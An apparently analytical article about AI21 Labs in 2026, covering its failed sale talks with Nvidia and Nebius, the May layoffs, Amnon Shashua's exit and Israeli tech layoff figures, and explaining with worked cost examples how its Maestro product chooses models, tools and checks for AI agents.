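Nebius had a clear commercial reason for a deal. Computing power is much the same from one supplier to the next, so a company that rents it out can earn more by also offering software that customers find hard to replace. Earlier in 2026 Nebius had bought the Israeli start-up Tavily for up to $400 million as part of a plan to offer a single platform for building and running AI agents. Calcalist thought AI21 would add language models to this platform. Maestro, the product Nebius eventually took, seems an even better match.

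While the AI21 talks were still open, Nebius agreed to buy Eigen AI, a Californian start-up with 20 employees, as Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026) reported on 1 May. Eigen improves the efficiency of open models from companies such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. The price, mostly in shares, comes to about $32 million per employee, more than twice the highest figure reported for AI21.

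Nebius's talks with AI21 ended on or shortly before 18 May. Calcalist reported that day that the two companies had signed a commercial partnership instead, and AI21 announced its layoffs at the same time. Under the agreement, Nebius would build Maestro into its cloud services. According to AI21, Nebius was one of several large international companies whose contracts with it were together worth tens of millions of dollars.

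This sum covers several customers, and neither Calcalist nor Globes gave a separate figure for Nebius in its report that day. A contract's total value can also be spread over several years. For example, $60 million of three-year contracts would bring in $20 million a year. The companies have not disclosed the length of the Nebius contract, whether Nebius pays a fixed amount or by usage, or whether it has any exclusive rights to Maestro.

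A day later Calcalist published a different account of the arrangement. Its sources said Nebius was paying AI21 tens of millions of dollars for its engineering team, much of which was expected to move to Nebius's offices in Tel Aviv. Calcalist called this an "acquihire-style arrangement". AI21 denied that the company had been sold and said the agreement was commercial. It confirmed earlier talks with Nebius about an investment or a sale, and was unsure whether it would keep its own offices.

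The two versions may describe the same payment. A contract to build Maestro into Nebius's cloud could require AI21's engineers to work closely with Nebius, even in its building, while AI21 still employed them. The contract could also be a way to move the team to Nebius permanently. Which it is would depend on who employs the engineers and who owns the software they write, and neither company has published this.

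Either way, the sum was far below the December estimate. If Nebius had agreed to pay $90 million for all 70 or so people remaining at AI21, that would have been about $1.3 million each, roughly a tenth of what Calcalist had calculated for Nvidia. Later reports give some support to AI21's claim that it stayed independent. In November 2026, Gilad interviewed Shoham and Goshen as the company's remaining founders and mentioned a new product that Nvidia had embraced. This makes a complete transfer to Nebius unlikely, though some engineers may have moved.

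### Why neither sale went through

Nvidia has given no public reason for the end of its talks with AI21. Globes wrote in April that Nvidia had "pulled out", while Malik's summary of The Information's report says only that the deal did not work out. AI21 denied having held acquisition talks, so an explanation from it was unlikely. The May announcements state that the talks with Nebius had ended but also give no reason.

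Calcalist comes closest to explaining both failed sales, reporting that buyers would not pay the $2 billion to $3 billion that shareholders wanted. This fits what Globes had heard in December. Investors who had bought shares at a valuation of $1.4 billion had an obvious reason to hold out for more. They may have held out too long, since Globes reported in May, on the day of the layoffs, that they still wanted several billion dollars.

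The rest is conjecture. Nvidia may have decided that it could recruit the researchers it wanted one by one. Senior people had been leaving AI21 since the spring of 2025, and its headcount fell from about 200 in December to about 180 by May. Nvidia had also just committed $20 billion to Groq, but it had so much cash left that it could probably have afforded AI21 too.

Nebius's other purchases suggest that it could afford to pay highly for skilled staff and was willing to do so. In October 2026 it bought another Israeli start-up, the ten-month-old Inferize, for $100 million to $130 million, according to Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026). Inferize shortens the time needed to launch large AI models and, like Eigen, helps Nebius run models made by other companies. Buying AI21 would have meant taking on many employees outside research and engineering and a language-model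 business that needed constant spending. If Nebius mainly wanted Maestro, a contract gave it the software without those costs.

The failure of the Nvidia talks probably also weakened AI21's position with Nebius. By April, Nebius knew that a much richer company had considered buying AI21 and had either decided against it or failed to agree on terms. It also knew that AI21 had not completed a funding round since 2023. Nebius could wait, while AI21 had to keep paying about 180 employees.

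## The restructuring: the cuts of May 2026 and the reports of November

On 18 May 2026, AI21 told about 110 of its 180 employees that they would lose their jobs and announced that it would stop selling its language models as standalone products. There is no good evidence of any other restructuring that year. The claim that one followed in November probably comes from an interview that month with the two remaining founders, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen, about the company's crisis.

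### Who left and who stayed

The cut removed about 61% of the staff (110 of 180 people). AI21 had already been shrinking for more than two years, from 260 employees in 2023 to about 200 by the end of 2025. CTech, the English edition of Calcalist, reported that the company had shelved plans to expand considerably. The roughly 70 people left after 18 May were 27% of the 2023 workforce. They had a large floor in Tel Aviv that the company had leased when it employed about 250.

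Most of those who stayed were developers, and Calcalist reported that employees in nearly every other function were dismissed. Globes reported that the remaining staff worked mainly in research and product development. According to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff after sale talks*, most of the dismissed employees worked in Israel. None of the three gives a breakdown by department.

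AI21 must have dismissed some technical staff as well. Calcalist reported that most of the roughly 200 employees in December were AI specialists, which means more than 100 people. About 20 employees left between December and May, so more than 80 specialists remained even if everyone who left was a specialist. AI21 kept only about 70 people in total, so at least ten specialists lost their jobs, and more if some of the 70 were not specialists.

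The loss of the sales staff changed how AI21 could reach customers. People close to the company told Calcalist that it was returning to "pure technology development, with less need for marketing and sales", but someone still had to find companies that would pay for Maestro. AI21 could leave much of this to Nebius and to partners such as Wix, an Israeli website-building company that was going to base part of its activities on Maestro.

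Calcalist was unimpressed by Wix, whose market value had fallen by nearly half since January, to about $2.3 billion, and which was not regarded as a leader in AI. The criticism about AI leadership seems a little unfair, because a company that builds its own advanced models needs AI21's help less than one that assembles an agent from other companies' products. The fall in Wix's value is a better reason for doubt, because a partner in trouble may cut its spending on outside software.

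A rough calculation shows why AI21 might have settled on a staff of about 70. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year, including taxes and office space, and the company's Maestro contracts are worth $30 million. Both figures are illustrative, since AI21 has not published its costs and has put the value of the contracts only at "tens of millions of dollars". With 180 employees, the company would spend $36 million a year and use up the contract money in ten months. With 70, it would spend $14 million a year, and the money would last a little over two years. Computing costs would shorten both periods, and any cash left from earlier funding rounds would lengthen them.

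### What happened to the language models

AI21 stopped selling its models as separate products. A games company that paid AI21 to generate text for its players would therefore have to find another supplier, unless AI21 made an exception for existing customers. None of the reports from that week gives a date when customers would lose access. AI21 could still use its models inside Maestro, and Maestro customers would then pay for them indirectly.

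It is less clear whether AI21 kept developing its models, because press reports seem to contradict each other. On 18 May, Globes wrote that AI21's remaining employees would continue to develop Maestro and "improve the algorithms of its language models". The next day, Calcalist reported that the company had announced it was halting development of Jamba.

AI21's statement, which Globes quotes at the greatest length, confirms that the company stopped selling its models but leaves unclear whether it also stopped developing them. AI21 said it would "focus all of its resources" on agent optimisation, which favours Calcalist's version. But it also called the models "a major infrastructure for its expertise in the AI world", and a company would not normally abandon something it describes in this way. Calcalist's first report, on 18 May, mentioned only the end of sales. Calcalist may have learned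 from the company afterwards that development of Jamba had ended, or it may have assumed this because AI21 no longer sold the model.

Both versions could be right, because "developing Jamba" and "improving algorithms" can mean work on very different scales. For a new generation of Jamba, AI21 would have to train a large network from scratch, test it, release it and support its users. Improving an algorithm might mean making an existing model respond faster or teaching it to choose between two search tools. Seventy people could do that alongside Maestro, but they could hardly build a new Jamba. Most likely, AI21 stopped producing new versions of Jamba and kept as much model research as Maestro needed. In October, Nvidia listed AI21 among the firms that adapt Nvidia's models for customers, which is consistent with this, though such a firm can still improve its own models.

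### Why the cuts came in May

In its statement, AI21 said that developments in the field had forced it to "reexamine the company's activities from end to end". It said it now wanted to solve a problem many organisations face: they can build an agent but then struggle to adapt it as their business changes, and there are too many possible combinations of models, tools and checks to try them all by hand. The company thanked the departing employees, promised to help them find new work and predicted "an accelerated growth path" for itself.

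This explains the choice of Maestro better than it explains the timing. AI21 had launched Maestro fourteen months before the cuts. In December 2024, Goshen had published a column titled "A future beyond models", which appears on Calcalist's page of stories about the company. People close to AI21 told Calcalist in May 2026 that the change had "been building for a long time" and that two years earlier it was already understood that language models had limitations and that the future lay with agents. If the company had understood this by 2024, it took a long time to act on it.

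The sale talks did end in May. A company has good reason not to lay off staff while it is negotiating with potential buyers who mainly want those staff. Shareholders hoping for the price per employee reported in December would have had little reason to want a smaller workforce. Once the talks with Nebius ended, AI21 still had to pay salaries but no longer had a buyer to keep the staff for. The statement does not give this explanation, but AI21 announced the end of the talks and the layoffs on the same day.

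Nebius may also have influenced who stayed. If it was paying for AI21's engineers, as Calcalist's sources said and AI21 denied, AI21 had a reason to keep developers and let most other people go. But AI21 also needed developers to finish Maestro, so the make-up of the remaining staff fits both accounts of the Nebius contract.

Calcalist called the layoffs "a public acknowledgment of failure". That is hard to dispute for the language models, since AI21 itself said they did not earn enough. Globes wrote that AI21 had struggled to sell its models but had had "relative success" with its agent software, Maestro. This may only mean that Maestro sold better than the models, and it is impossible to tell how successful it was without revenue figures.

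### Shashua's departure

On 7 July, seven weeks after the cuts, news broke that Amnon Shashua intended to leave AI21 and its board. CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* gives no reason for his decision but describes his growing involvement in other companies, including doubleAI, which he co-founded with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer. DoubleAI has raised more than $220 million, some of it from Nvidia, and in October 2026 released Maxwell, a model meant to reduce customers' need for expensive graphics chips, as Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026) reported.

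In May, Calcalist had suggested that the founding of doubleAI was an early sign of fading confidence in AI21, but the dates do not fit this very well. Shashua invested in AI21's August 2023 funding round, only a few months before he started doubleAI. He may have lost faith in AI21 that quickly, but he has often run several companies at once, and he founded AI21 while running Mobileye. His decision to leave the board in 2026 is stronger evidence of lost confidence, because he could have remained chairman while giving most of his time to doubleAI, as he had been doing.

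The same Calcalist analysis reported that critics saw AI21's case for specialised models as an example of Shashua's habit of trying to educate a market rather than adapt to it. They also associated this habit with Mobileye and self-driving cars, though Mobileye's success partly supports his approach. A company that wants to change its customers' minds needs enough money to wait for them, and AI21 had far less than its larger rivals.

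It is unclear when Shashua left AI21, or whether he had fully left by December. In early November Gilad called Shoham and Goshen the remaining founders, which implies that Shashua had gone. But on 2 December Gilad wrote in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) that Shashua was "gradually reducing his role" in older companies such as Mobileye and AI21. That wording may be imprecise, since it covers both companies in one phrase. Shashua may also have kept his AI21 shares, since a founder who leaves a board does not have to sell them. Yoav Levine, a former AI21 researcher, also joined doubleAI.

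### The November interview

On 5 November Gilad published a long magazine interview with Shoham and Goshen in Globes. Its Hebrew headline quotes the founders as saying, "We went through five stages of grief in an hour". The phrase refers to a well-known theory that people respond to loss with denial, anger, bargaining, depression and then acceptance. The rest of the headline describes the interview as the founders' view of "the crisis and the new promise".

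Gilad's summary lists three troubles: AI21 had changed its business focus four times, had dismissed 60% of its employees and had to cope with Shashua's exit. It then introduces the founders' account of "the healthy parting", "the mistakes along the way" and a new product that Nvidia had embraced. The word "healthy" suggests that Shoham and Goshen described Shashua's exit as friendly, but the summary doesn't put the word in quotation marks, so it may be an editor's choice. Either way, they have good reason to speak kindly of him, because they still run the company and he is a famous former partner who may still own part of it.

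The summary does not list the four changes of focus, but they can be counted from AI21's history. The company began with Wordtune. It then turned to selling general language models in 2021, was promoting narrower ones by late 2023, added Maestro in 2025, and gave up everything except Maestro in 2026. The list would be different if Jamba were counted as a separate stage or the narrower models were left out.

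Calcalist complained that AI21 did too many things at once. AI21 also changed focus too often, and this added to the problem because it was slow to close an old business after starting a new one. It kept developing Wordtune for about four years after it turned to selling models, and it sold Jamba and Maestro together for more than a year. Each change of direction therefore added costs before it saved any money.

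The summary also does not specify the mistakes. One may be the decision not to build a public chatbot, which Shoham was already unsure about in 2025.

The 60% in the summary is the May figure, rounded down from 61%. A reader who saw only the date and the summary could conclude that AI21 had just dismissed most of its staff. A second cut of that size would have shrunk the company from about 70 people to about 28, and would have been the main news of the interview.

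Other coverage supports the earlier date. CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) records cuts up to 18 November and includes AI21 only once, under 18 May. The list is fairly thorough and includes one company that cut about nine jobs, so it would probably have included a small second round at a company as well known as AI21. On 24 November, Calcalist's page of stories about AI21 had nothing newer than Shashua's planned departure in July.

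A second possible source of confusion is an entry about a different company in CTech's list for 5 November, the day the interview appeared. That company, whose executives are named in the entry as Ron Mokady and Misha Feinstein, was cutting about 20 of its 60 employees and bringing its model development together in Israel. Readers could mistake it for AI21, an Israeli model developer with about 70 employees.

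AI21 may still have shrunk after May without a second restructuring. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) describes how people tend to resign from companies that have made layoffs, because they fear another round. Some engineers may also have moved to Nebius, as Calcalist's sources expected. Lists of layoffs would not include these departures, but even a few would matter to a company of 70 people.

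### How AI21 compares with the autumn layoffs

Many other Israeli technology companies made cuts in November, even if AI21 did not. Globes' *Layoffs mounting up* (2026) counted nearly 2,000 dismissals between the start of October and 17 November, some of them outside Israel. The software company Nice accounted for 500. The total excludes AI21's 110 dismissals, which would have made up more than 5% of it.

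The causes varied a good deal. Axonius, which makes security software, was reorganising its engineering department around AI-driven methods of writing code. Innoviz, which makes sensors for cars, had to wait longer for payments because a large customer had postponed a vehicle launch by a year. CTech puts the Innoviz cut at 80 jobs, while Globes' *Auto-tech co Innoviz to lay off 25% of workforce* (2026) puts it at 90.

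| Company | Date in 2026 | Jobs cut | Reported reason or background | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | 18 May | About 110 of 180 | Models earned too little; move to agent optimisation | Globes |
| Nice | October or November | 500 | Wants to support customers that offer AI products | Globes |
| Axonius | 9 November | 66 | New, AI-driven way of developing software | Globes |
| Innoviz | 11 November | 80 or 90 | Customer postponed a vehicle launch | CTech |
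| eToro, a trading platform | 15 November | Dozens planned | Quarterly profit down 74% | CTech |

The number of dismissals in the autumn does not prove that layoffs had become more common, although it looks alarming. The Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that supports industrial research, and the pay consultancy Zviran had surveyed companies in the second half of June. The 210 core technology companies in the sample employed about 130,000 people. On average, companies had dismissed 2.8% of their staff in the first half of the year, while 4.3% had resigned and new recruits had added 8%.

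If the same rate applied to all of Israel's roughly 424,000 technology employees, about 12,000 people lost their jobs in those six months, or roughly 460 a week. Globes' autumn total comes to fewer than 300 a week. The two figures are not directly comparable, because companies reported all dismissals in the survey, including those of individuals for poor performance, while newspapers mostly hear about large rounds. A list of well-known layoffs can therefore give a misleading idea of the whole industry.

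AI21 belonged to the two groups that the survey found to be in most difficulty. Software companies had dismissed 6.6% of their staff, compared with 1.1% at hardware companies, and companies with 50 to 200 employees had dismissed 8.7%. At a rate of 8.7%, a company of 180 would have dismissed about 16 people, but AI21 dismissed seven times as many. Its size and industry can explain some cuts in 2026, but not cuts this large.

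Announcing the results, the Israel Innovation Authority (2026) blamed cash-flow problems, rising employment costs and the exchange rate for the difficulties of medium-sized companies. The exchange rate matters because many Israeli companies earn or raise money in dollars but pay salaries in shekels. A monthly salary of 30,000 shekels costs about $8,100 when a dollar buys 3.7 shekels, but $10,000 when it buys 3. Of the companies that made broad layoffs, 17.6% gave the exchange rate as a reason. AI21 had raised its money in dollars and employed many people in Israel, so a strong shekel would have hurt it too, though the company did not mention this in May.

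AI was a less common reason for layoffs than headlines suggested. Only 7% of the companies in the survey reported that AI tools had contributed to broad layoffs, while 28% reported efficiency measures. The researchers asked about hiring and layoffs before asking about AI in detail, to avoid suggesting the answer. The effect on recruitment was growing faster. The share of companies that had hired fewer people because of AI rose from 3% to 10% in six months. Among companies that planned further layoffs, half expected AI to play some part, and 17% expected it to play a significant one.

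AI hurt AI21 mainly through competition from other companies' models. Nothing in its statement suggests that software had taken over the work of the 110 people it dismissed, and most of those who stayed were developers, the group that AI-driven programming might be expected to affect first. A clearer case of AI replacing workers is a company on CTech's list that cut 60 jobs in July. Many of those jobs were held by legal analysts whose knowledge had helped build the AI system that the company's business now depends on.

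Some of the autumn cuts had a similar cause to AI21's. On 3 November CTech reported on a software company whose customers were delaying large purchases while new AI tools challenged its older products. Advances in AI reduced the value of what both companies sold, though AI21 was itself an AI company.

The closest parallel is Explorium, which appears in the list a day before the Globes interview. Like AI21, it began in 2017 and later turned to tools for AI agents, and one of its founders had left to concentrate on another company. Its founders said that it had kept growing over the past year but that they could not turn this into a sustainable business, so moving to agents evidently did not guarantee survival. Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026) reported in September that Intel, too, had closed its Israeli laboratories for research on agents and on running AI models more efficiently.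 These laboratories worked on problems close to the one AI21 had chosen in May.

Programmers dismissed from AI21 also had a much better chance of finding similar work than people who had managed sales or marketing teams. Globes cites figures from Israel's Employment Service showing 95 open technology jobs for every 100 job seekers in September 2026, down from 135 three years earlier. For managers, there were only about ten for every 100.

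## Maestro: how agent optimisation works

After AI21 stopped selling its language models on their own, its income depended on Maestro, which chooses the parts of an AI agent and how they work together. A complete set of these choices, called a configuration, consists of the models, the tools, the execution strategy and the checks. The execution strategy is the plan for using the models, such as attempting a task once, or attempting it three times and keeping the best result.

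The number of configurations grows very quickly. Take a research agent that plans its work, searches for information and writes a report. If its developer can pick any of five models for each of these three jobs, and has a choice of three search tools, four execution strategies and three kinds of check, the total is:

5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 4,500 configurations

Testing all 4,500 configurations on 100 tasks each, at 15 cents a task, would cost $67,500. Adding a sixth model would raise the number of configurations to 7,776. Most developers can therefore try only a few that look sensible and keep the best.

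Such guesswork can miss good combinations. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a widely used set of programming problems, built an agent that alternated between two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. It solved 333 of 500 problems, more than either model solved alone. Combinations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no particular improvement, which would have been hard to predict without testing them. *Why Your Agent Needs a Model Combo Optimizer* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, argues that customers have more to gain from choosing models well than from anything a provider can do to run the same models more efficiently.

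### From checking answers to choosing configurations

In 2025 AI21 presented Maestro mainly as a way to get reliable answers. The user wrote a request and a list of requirements, which could include a maximum cost. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch in March that Maestro split the task into steps, compared several ways of carrying them out and picked the one most likely to give a correct answer. It checked the work against the requirements and, according to Contrary Research, returned a score for how well the result met each one. For example, if someone asked for a lease summary of under 200 words with clause numbers, the system could count the words, look for the numbers and try again if any were missing.

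Maestro went live on 8 July 2025, according to AI21 Labs' release notes (2025). AI21 added models from Mistral in August and open models hosted by the cloud company Together AI in November. In July 2025, Shoham wrote in MIT Technology Review that "we need to stop treating LLMs [large language models] as standalone products", though AI21 continued to sell its own models that way for another ten months.

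By May 2026 AI21 was describing Maestro as a tool for tuning a whole agent. In the statement Globes quoted, the company said Maestro learns to predict the cost and probability of success of every possible configuration, runs simulations and then finds the best combination of models and tools. AI21 did not explain in the statement how the predictions work, but similar systems suggest how each step might work.

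The system needs some real results to learn from. It might run 200 of the 4,500 configurations on 50 tasks each, which would cost $1,500 at 15 cents a task. A statistical model trained on these results could learn, for instance, that a better planner helps more than a better writer, or that a second check adds little once the first is good. It could then estimate how well the other 4,300 configurations would perform without running them. This works if each part has about the same effect in every configuration. The estimates could miss a pair of models that complement each other, as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 did.

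A simulation can be a simple calculation from past results. If the records show which tasks each of two models solved and what each attempt cost, a program can work out how an agent using both would have done, without calling either model again. AI21's product page, *AI21 Maestro*, mentions "offline simulations" through which agents learn about a customer's data before they start work.

The final choice is a trade-off between success, cost and time. A common way to write it, though not necessarily the one AI21 uses, is:

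choose the configuration *c* that maximises P(c) − w × C(c), subject to T(c) ≤ T_max

Here P(c) is the expected share of tasks that the configuration completes successfully, C(c) is its expected cost per task in dollars, T(c) is the time it takes and T_max is the longest the customer will wait. The weight *w* is how much success the customer would give up to save a dollar. If each success is worth $5 to the customer, *w* is 1/5.

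### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A small model costs $0.02 per task and succeeds on 70% of tasks, while a large one costs $0.40 and succeeds on 90%. The developer could use either alone, or run the small model first, check its answer for $0.01 and pass the tasks it failed to the large model. The large model solves 70% of these, below its usual 90%, because tasks that a small model fails tend to be harder.

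With a perfect checker, 30% of the tasks go on to the large model:

success = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91

cost = $0.02 + $0.01 + 0.30 × $0.40 = $0.15

The combination is slightly more accurate than the large model and costs less than half as much. But suppose the checker misses a third of the failures. Then only 20% of the tasks go on to the large model, and the customer receives the missed failures as if they were correct:

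success = 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.84

cost = $0.02 + $0.01 + 0.20 × $0.40 = $0.11

The table's last two columns apply the formula to a customer who values a success at $1 (*w* = 1) and one who values it at $10 (*w* = 0.1).

| Configuration | Success | Cost per task | Result if a success is worth $1 | Result if a success is worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 70% | $0.02 | 0.68 | 0.698 |
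| Large model alone | 90% | $0.40 | 0.50 | 0.860 |
| Both, perfect checker | 91% | $0.15 | 0.76 | 0.895 |
| Both, checker misses a third of failures | 84% | $0.11 | 0.73 | 0.829 |

With the perfect checker, the combination is the best choice for both customers. With the imperfect one, it is best only when a success is worth between about 64 cents and $4.83. Below that range, the small model alone is better value, and above it, using the large model every time is. So a shop answering delivery questions and a bank reviewing loan contracts might need different configurations even if they used the same models.

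A real checker also rejects some correct answers. If it rejected a tenth of the small model's correct answers, another 7% of tasks would go to the large model, adding 2.8 cents to the average cost. A time limit can also rule out the combination. If the small model takes 20 seconds, the check 5 and the large model 60, a task that needs all three takes 85 seconds, which is too long for a customer who will never wait more than 70.

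### AI21's tests

The first published results came from AI21's internal evaluations in 2025. According to Contrary Research, AI21 said that Maestro improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 50% and brought reasoning models such as o3-mini to 95%. The tests included IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. The 50% figure is the best case and presumably a relative gain, which would take a model from 60% accuracy to 90%. IFEval also suits Maestro unusually well, because a program can check a word limit with certainty but can't do the same for the accuracy of a legal summary.

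In April 2026 AI21 tested Maestro on research agents. Morag's *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank* ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art") describes the tests, which used two benchmarks, and Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, lists the post that month. Maestro varied the models, the agent's set-up, the number of attempts and the use of "critique-repair loops", in which one step looks for faults in a draft and the next corrects them. The result was a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without being worse on another. In the worked example with the imperfect checker, all three options are on the frontier. With the perfect checker, the large model alone is no longer on it, because the combination is cheaper and more accurate.

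One of the two benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus, consists of questions that require a lot of searching. Chen et al. (2026) gave it a fixed collection of human-verified documents, so that researchers can tell whether a better score comes from the search tool or from the model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an old method that matches keywords. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed fewer searches. Changing one tool added 14 percentage points, which supports AI21's view that configurations matter. An optimiser should therefore have to beat the better of these two set-ups, since a competent developer would have tried it.

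The other benchmark, Deep Research Bench, grades long reports that have no single correct answer. The research company FutureSearch runs a separate test with almost the same name. Its scores illustrate the trade-off with real prices, though they are not a baseline for AI21's. FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* reports that Claude 4.6 Opus scored 53.1% at its low setting for $0.24 per task and 55% at its high setting for $0.55. If the scores are treated as success rates, each extra success at the high setting cost about $16, which some customers would gladly pay but many would not.

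AI21's largest experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Sternbach reports more than 200,000 runs with Maestro in *How to scale agentic evaluation*, enough to go through the whole set 400 times. Repeating the set helps because luck affects the scores. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will typically score between about 76.5% and 83.5% on 500 problems, so one pass can't reliably separate two configurations that differ by two points. But even at ten cents a run, 200,000 runs would cost $20,000, so most customers would need Maestro to predict well from far fewer.

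Dagan explains in *Elevating long-horizon agentic tasks with orchestrated Test-Time Compute* that Maestro follows a structured plan, can run several attempts in parallel, and uses software outside the language model to decide what to do next. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will be right 97% of the time. In practice, a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and the system still has to recognise the right attempt. *Weak-Model Critic-Comparator*, which describes a different system, offers some support for generating several attempts and choosing among them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, wrote eight solutions to each SWE-bench problem, and the system ran the code to pick one. It scored 76.4%, matching the much larger Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking.

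These results make it plausible that Maestro works, at least on tasks where results are easy to check. But AI21 chose and ran the tests itself. A more convincing test would give an experienced engineer the same budget as Maestro and compare the two resulting agents on tasks that weren't used to develop either. It would also include the cost of the search. If the search cost $1,500 and found a configuration that saved 25 cents a task, the customer would break even after 6,000 tasks.

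### The new product that Nvidia embraced

The summary of Gilad's November interview mentions a new product that Nvidia had embraced but does not name it. Maestro was already 20 months old by then, so the best candidate is a router that AI21 described in a June post, listed in Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026). A router selects which model handles each request. AI21 presented this one as a way to automate agent optimisation at a time when businesses were growing more worried about the cost of running their agents.

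The router seems to be part of Maestro or sold alongside it. AI Engineer's *AI21 Labs* (2026), a conference organiser's profile that was current in late August, lists three things AI21's tools do: adjust execution strategies, choose combinations of models and agent software, and route calls between models to balance cost and quality. The first two closely match what AI21 said about Maestro in May.

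Nvidia would have a reason to like such a product, because it gives away its own Nemotron models and a router makes it easier for a business to move simple work from an expensive private model to a cheap open one. However, Gilad may not have meant the router, as AI21 may have released something else between June and November. In December 2025 SiliconANGLE speculated that if Nvidia bought AI21, it might add Maestro to AI Enterprise, the software suite it supplies with its chips.

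### Other ways to tune an agent

Routing alone is the simplest alternative to a system like Maestro. A router sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, without changing anything else about the agent. It saves the most money when requests vary widely in difficulty and the router can predict which are hard before any model has tried them.

Prompt optimisers change a model's instructions but not the model itself. A program such as DSPy or TextGrad tries different wordings, measures the results and keeps what works. DataRobot's *Designing Pareto-optimal GenAI workflows with syftr* treats prompt optimisation as a separate task that developers can combine with the choice of models and tools.

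DataRobot's free program, syftr, is probably the closest rival to Maestro. *Syftr* (Conway et al., 2025) describes how it searches for configurations that answer questions from a collection of documents. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method that estimates from the results so far which configuration would be most useful to test next, and it stops testing configurations that are clearly poor. On average it found configurations nine times cheaper than the most accurate ones while keeping most of their accuracy. To attract customers, AI21 therefore has to predict better than syftr, cover more kinds of agent or save customers the trouble of running the search themselves.

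A second system called Maestro, from the company RELAI, is unrelated to AI21. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2025) present it in *Maestro* as a program that also changes the agent's structure, meaning which components it has and how information passes between them. They argue that choosing better models or prompts cannot repair an agent whose structure is wrong. For example, if a research agent has no step for comparing conflicting sources, a stronger writing model may only make the conflict harder to notice. RELAI's program also uses written feedback on what went wrong, which can be more informative than a score.

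*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) instead trains a language model, the Conductor, to direct other models. The Conductor writes their instructions and can use models that a customer picks, including private ones. This may suit varied tasks better than a fixed configuration. But a language model still makes the decisions, whereas Dagan's design for AI21 deliberately keeps them outside the language model.

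The underlying problem is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described it as choosing the best algorithm for each task from the task's features. At Stanford in the early 2000s, Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, then his doctoral student, predicted how long different algorithms would take on a problem so that a program could pick the fastest. Maestro applies a similar idea to parts that cost more and fail less predictably.

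### Will customers need an optimiser?

Better models may make much of this tuning unnecessary. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The elaborate combination of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 had solved 66.6% a year earlier, so a customer who spent that year tuning an agent could have done better by waiting for the newer model.

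The software company Atlassian reached a similar conclusion about its own assistant. It had divided the work among specialised agents because earlier models handled long texts and long lists of tools poorly. Newer models could handle both, and dividing the work now kept them from getting all the information they needed, so Atlassian switched to a single model working in a single loop.

Nvidia, however, reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 30% to 100%. So even a very strong model can gain a great deal from the software around it when the task is new and long. Tuning may help most on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and that limit may move with each new generation.

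AI21's reply is mostly about money. In its June post, the company argued that the concern had shifted from the quality of agents to the cost of running them at scale, and that manual tuning goes out of date whenever the models change. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per problem in Vals AI's test. A company with a million such tasks a year would pay $1.29 million and could save a lot by giving the easier ones to something cheaper. This is a good answer for companies with many tasks, but buying the strongest model is simpler for a firm with a few hundred a year.

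In April 2026, Shoham also argued in CTech's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* that businesses will not trust a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and that developers have to add outside tools and checks to make it reliable. But an optimiser can only choose among existing checks. If none of them detects a bad medical summary, the optimiser can't make the summaries trustworthy.

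Predictions can also fail when the work changes. In the worked example, suppose the company launches a new product and customers start asking unfamiliar questions. The small model now succeeds on 50% of tasks instead of 70%, the large one still solves 70% of the tasks it receives, and the checker still misses a third of the small model's failures. Maestro would have predicted 84% success at 11 cents, but the company would get 73% at 16 cents. The company might notice the higher bill before the lower quality, because the missed failures look like successes.

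According to Morag, Maestro can adjust a configuration in real time as constraints change, without anyone repeating the experiments. That should help when a customer cuts its budget or wants faster answers, since the old predictions still hold. Adapting is harder when the tasks change or a supplier updates a model, because Maestro then needs new evidence of what works. AI21 cites frequent changes as an argument against manual tuning, but they also make Maestro's predictions less reliable.

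The most serious threat to AI21's business is probably that large companies can offer the same service. Shoham himself pointed out that ChatGPT already has a system that decides which model or tool to use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells tools for comparing configurations, and its *Model invocation and token cost optimization* advises customers to save premium models for tasks that need them. AWS recommends testing a new configuration on a tenth of the traffic for at least a week and at least 1,000 completed tasks. That is a sound way to test a configuration that has already been shortlisted, but testing 4,500 of them one after another would take about 86 years, so there is still room for software that narrows the choice first.

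AI21's main advantage over the large model developers is that it can recommend anyone's models. OpenAI has little reason to send a customer's easy questions to a cheaper rival. AI21 had a similar conflict of interest while it sold Jamba, but removed most of it by giving up those sales in May. The advantage is weaker against Amazon, which also offers models from many companies. AI21 announced in *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC* that customers could run Maestro inside their own private section of Amazon's cloud and connect it to the models there. Amazon therefore helps AI21 reach customers but could also replace it.

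### Wix and the other customers

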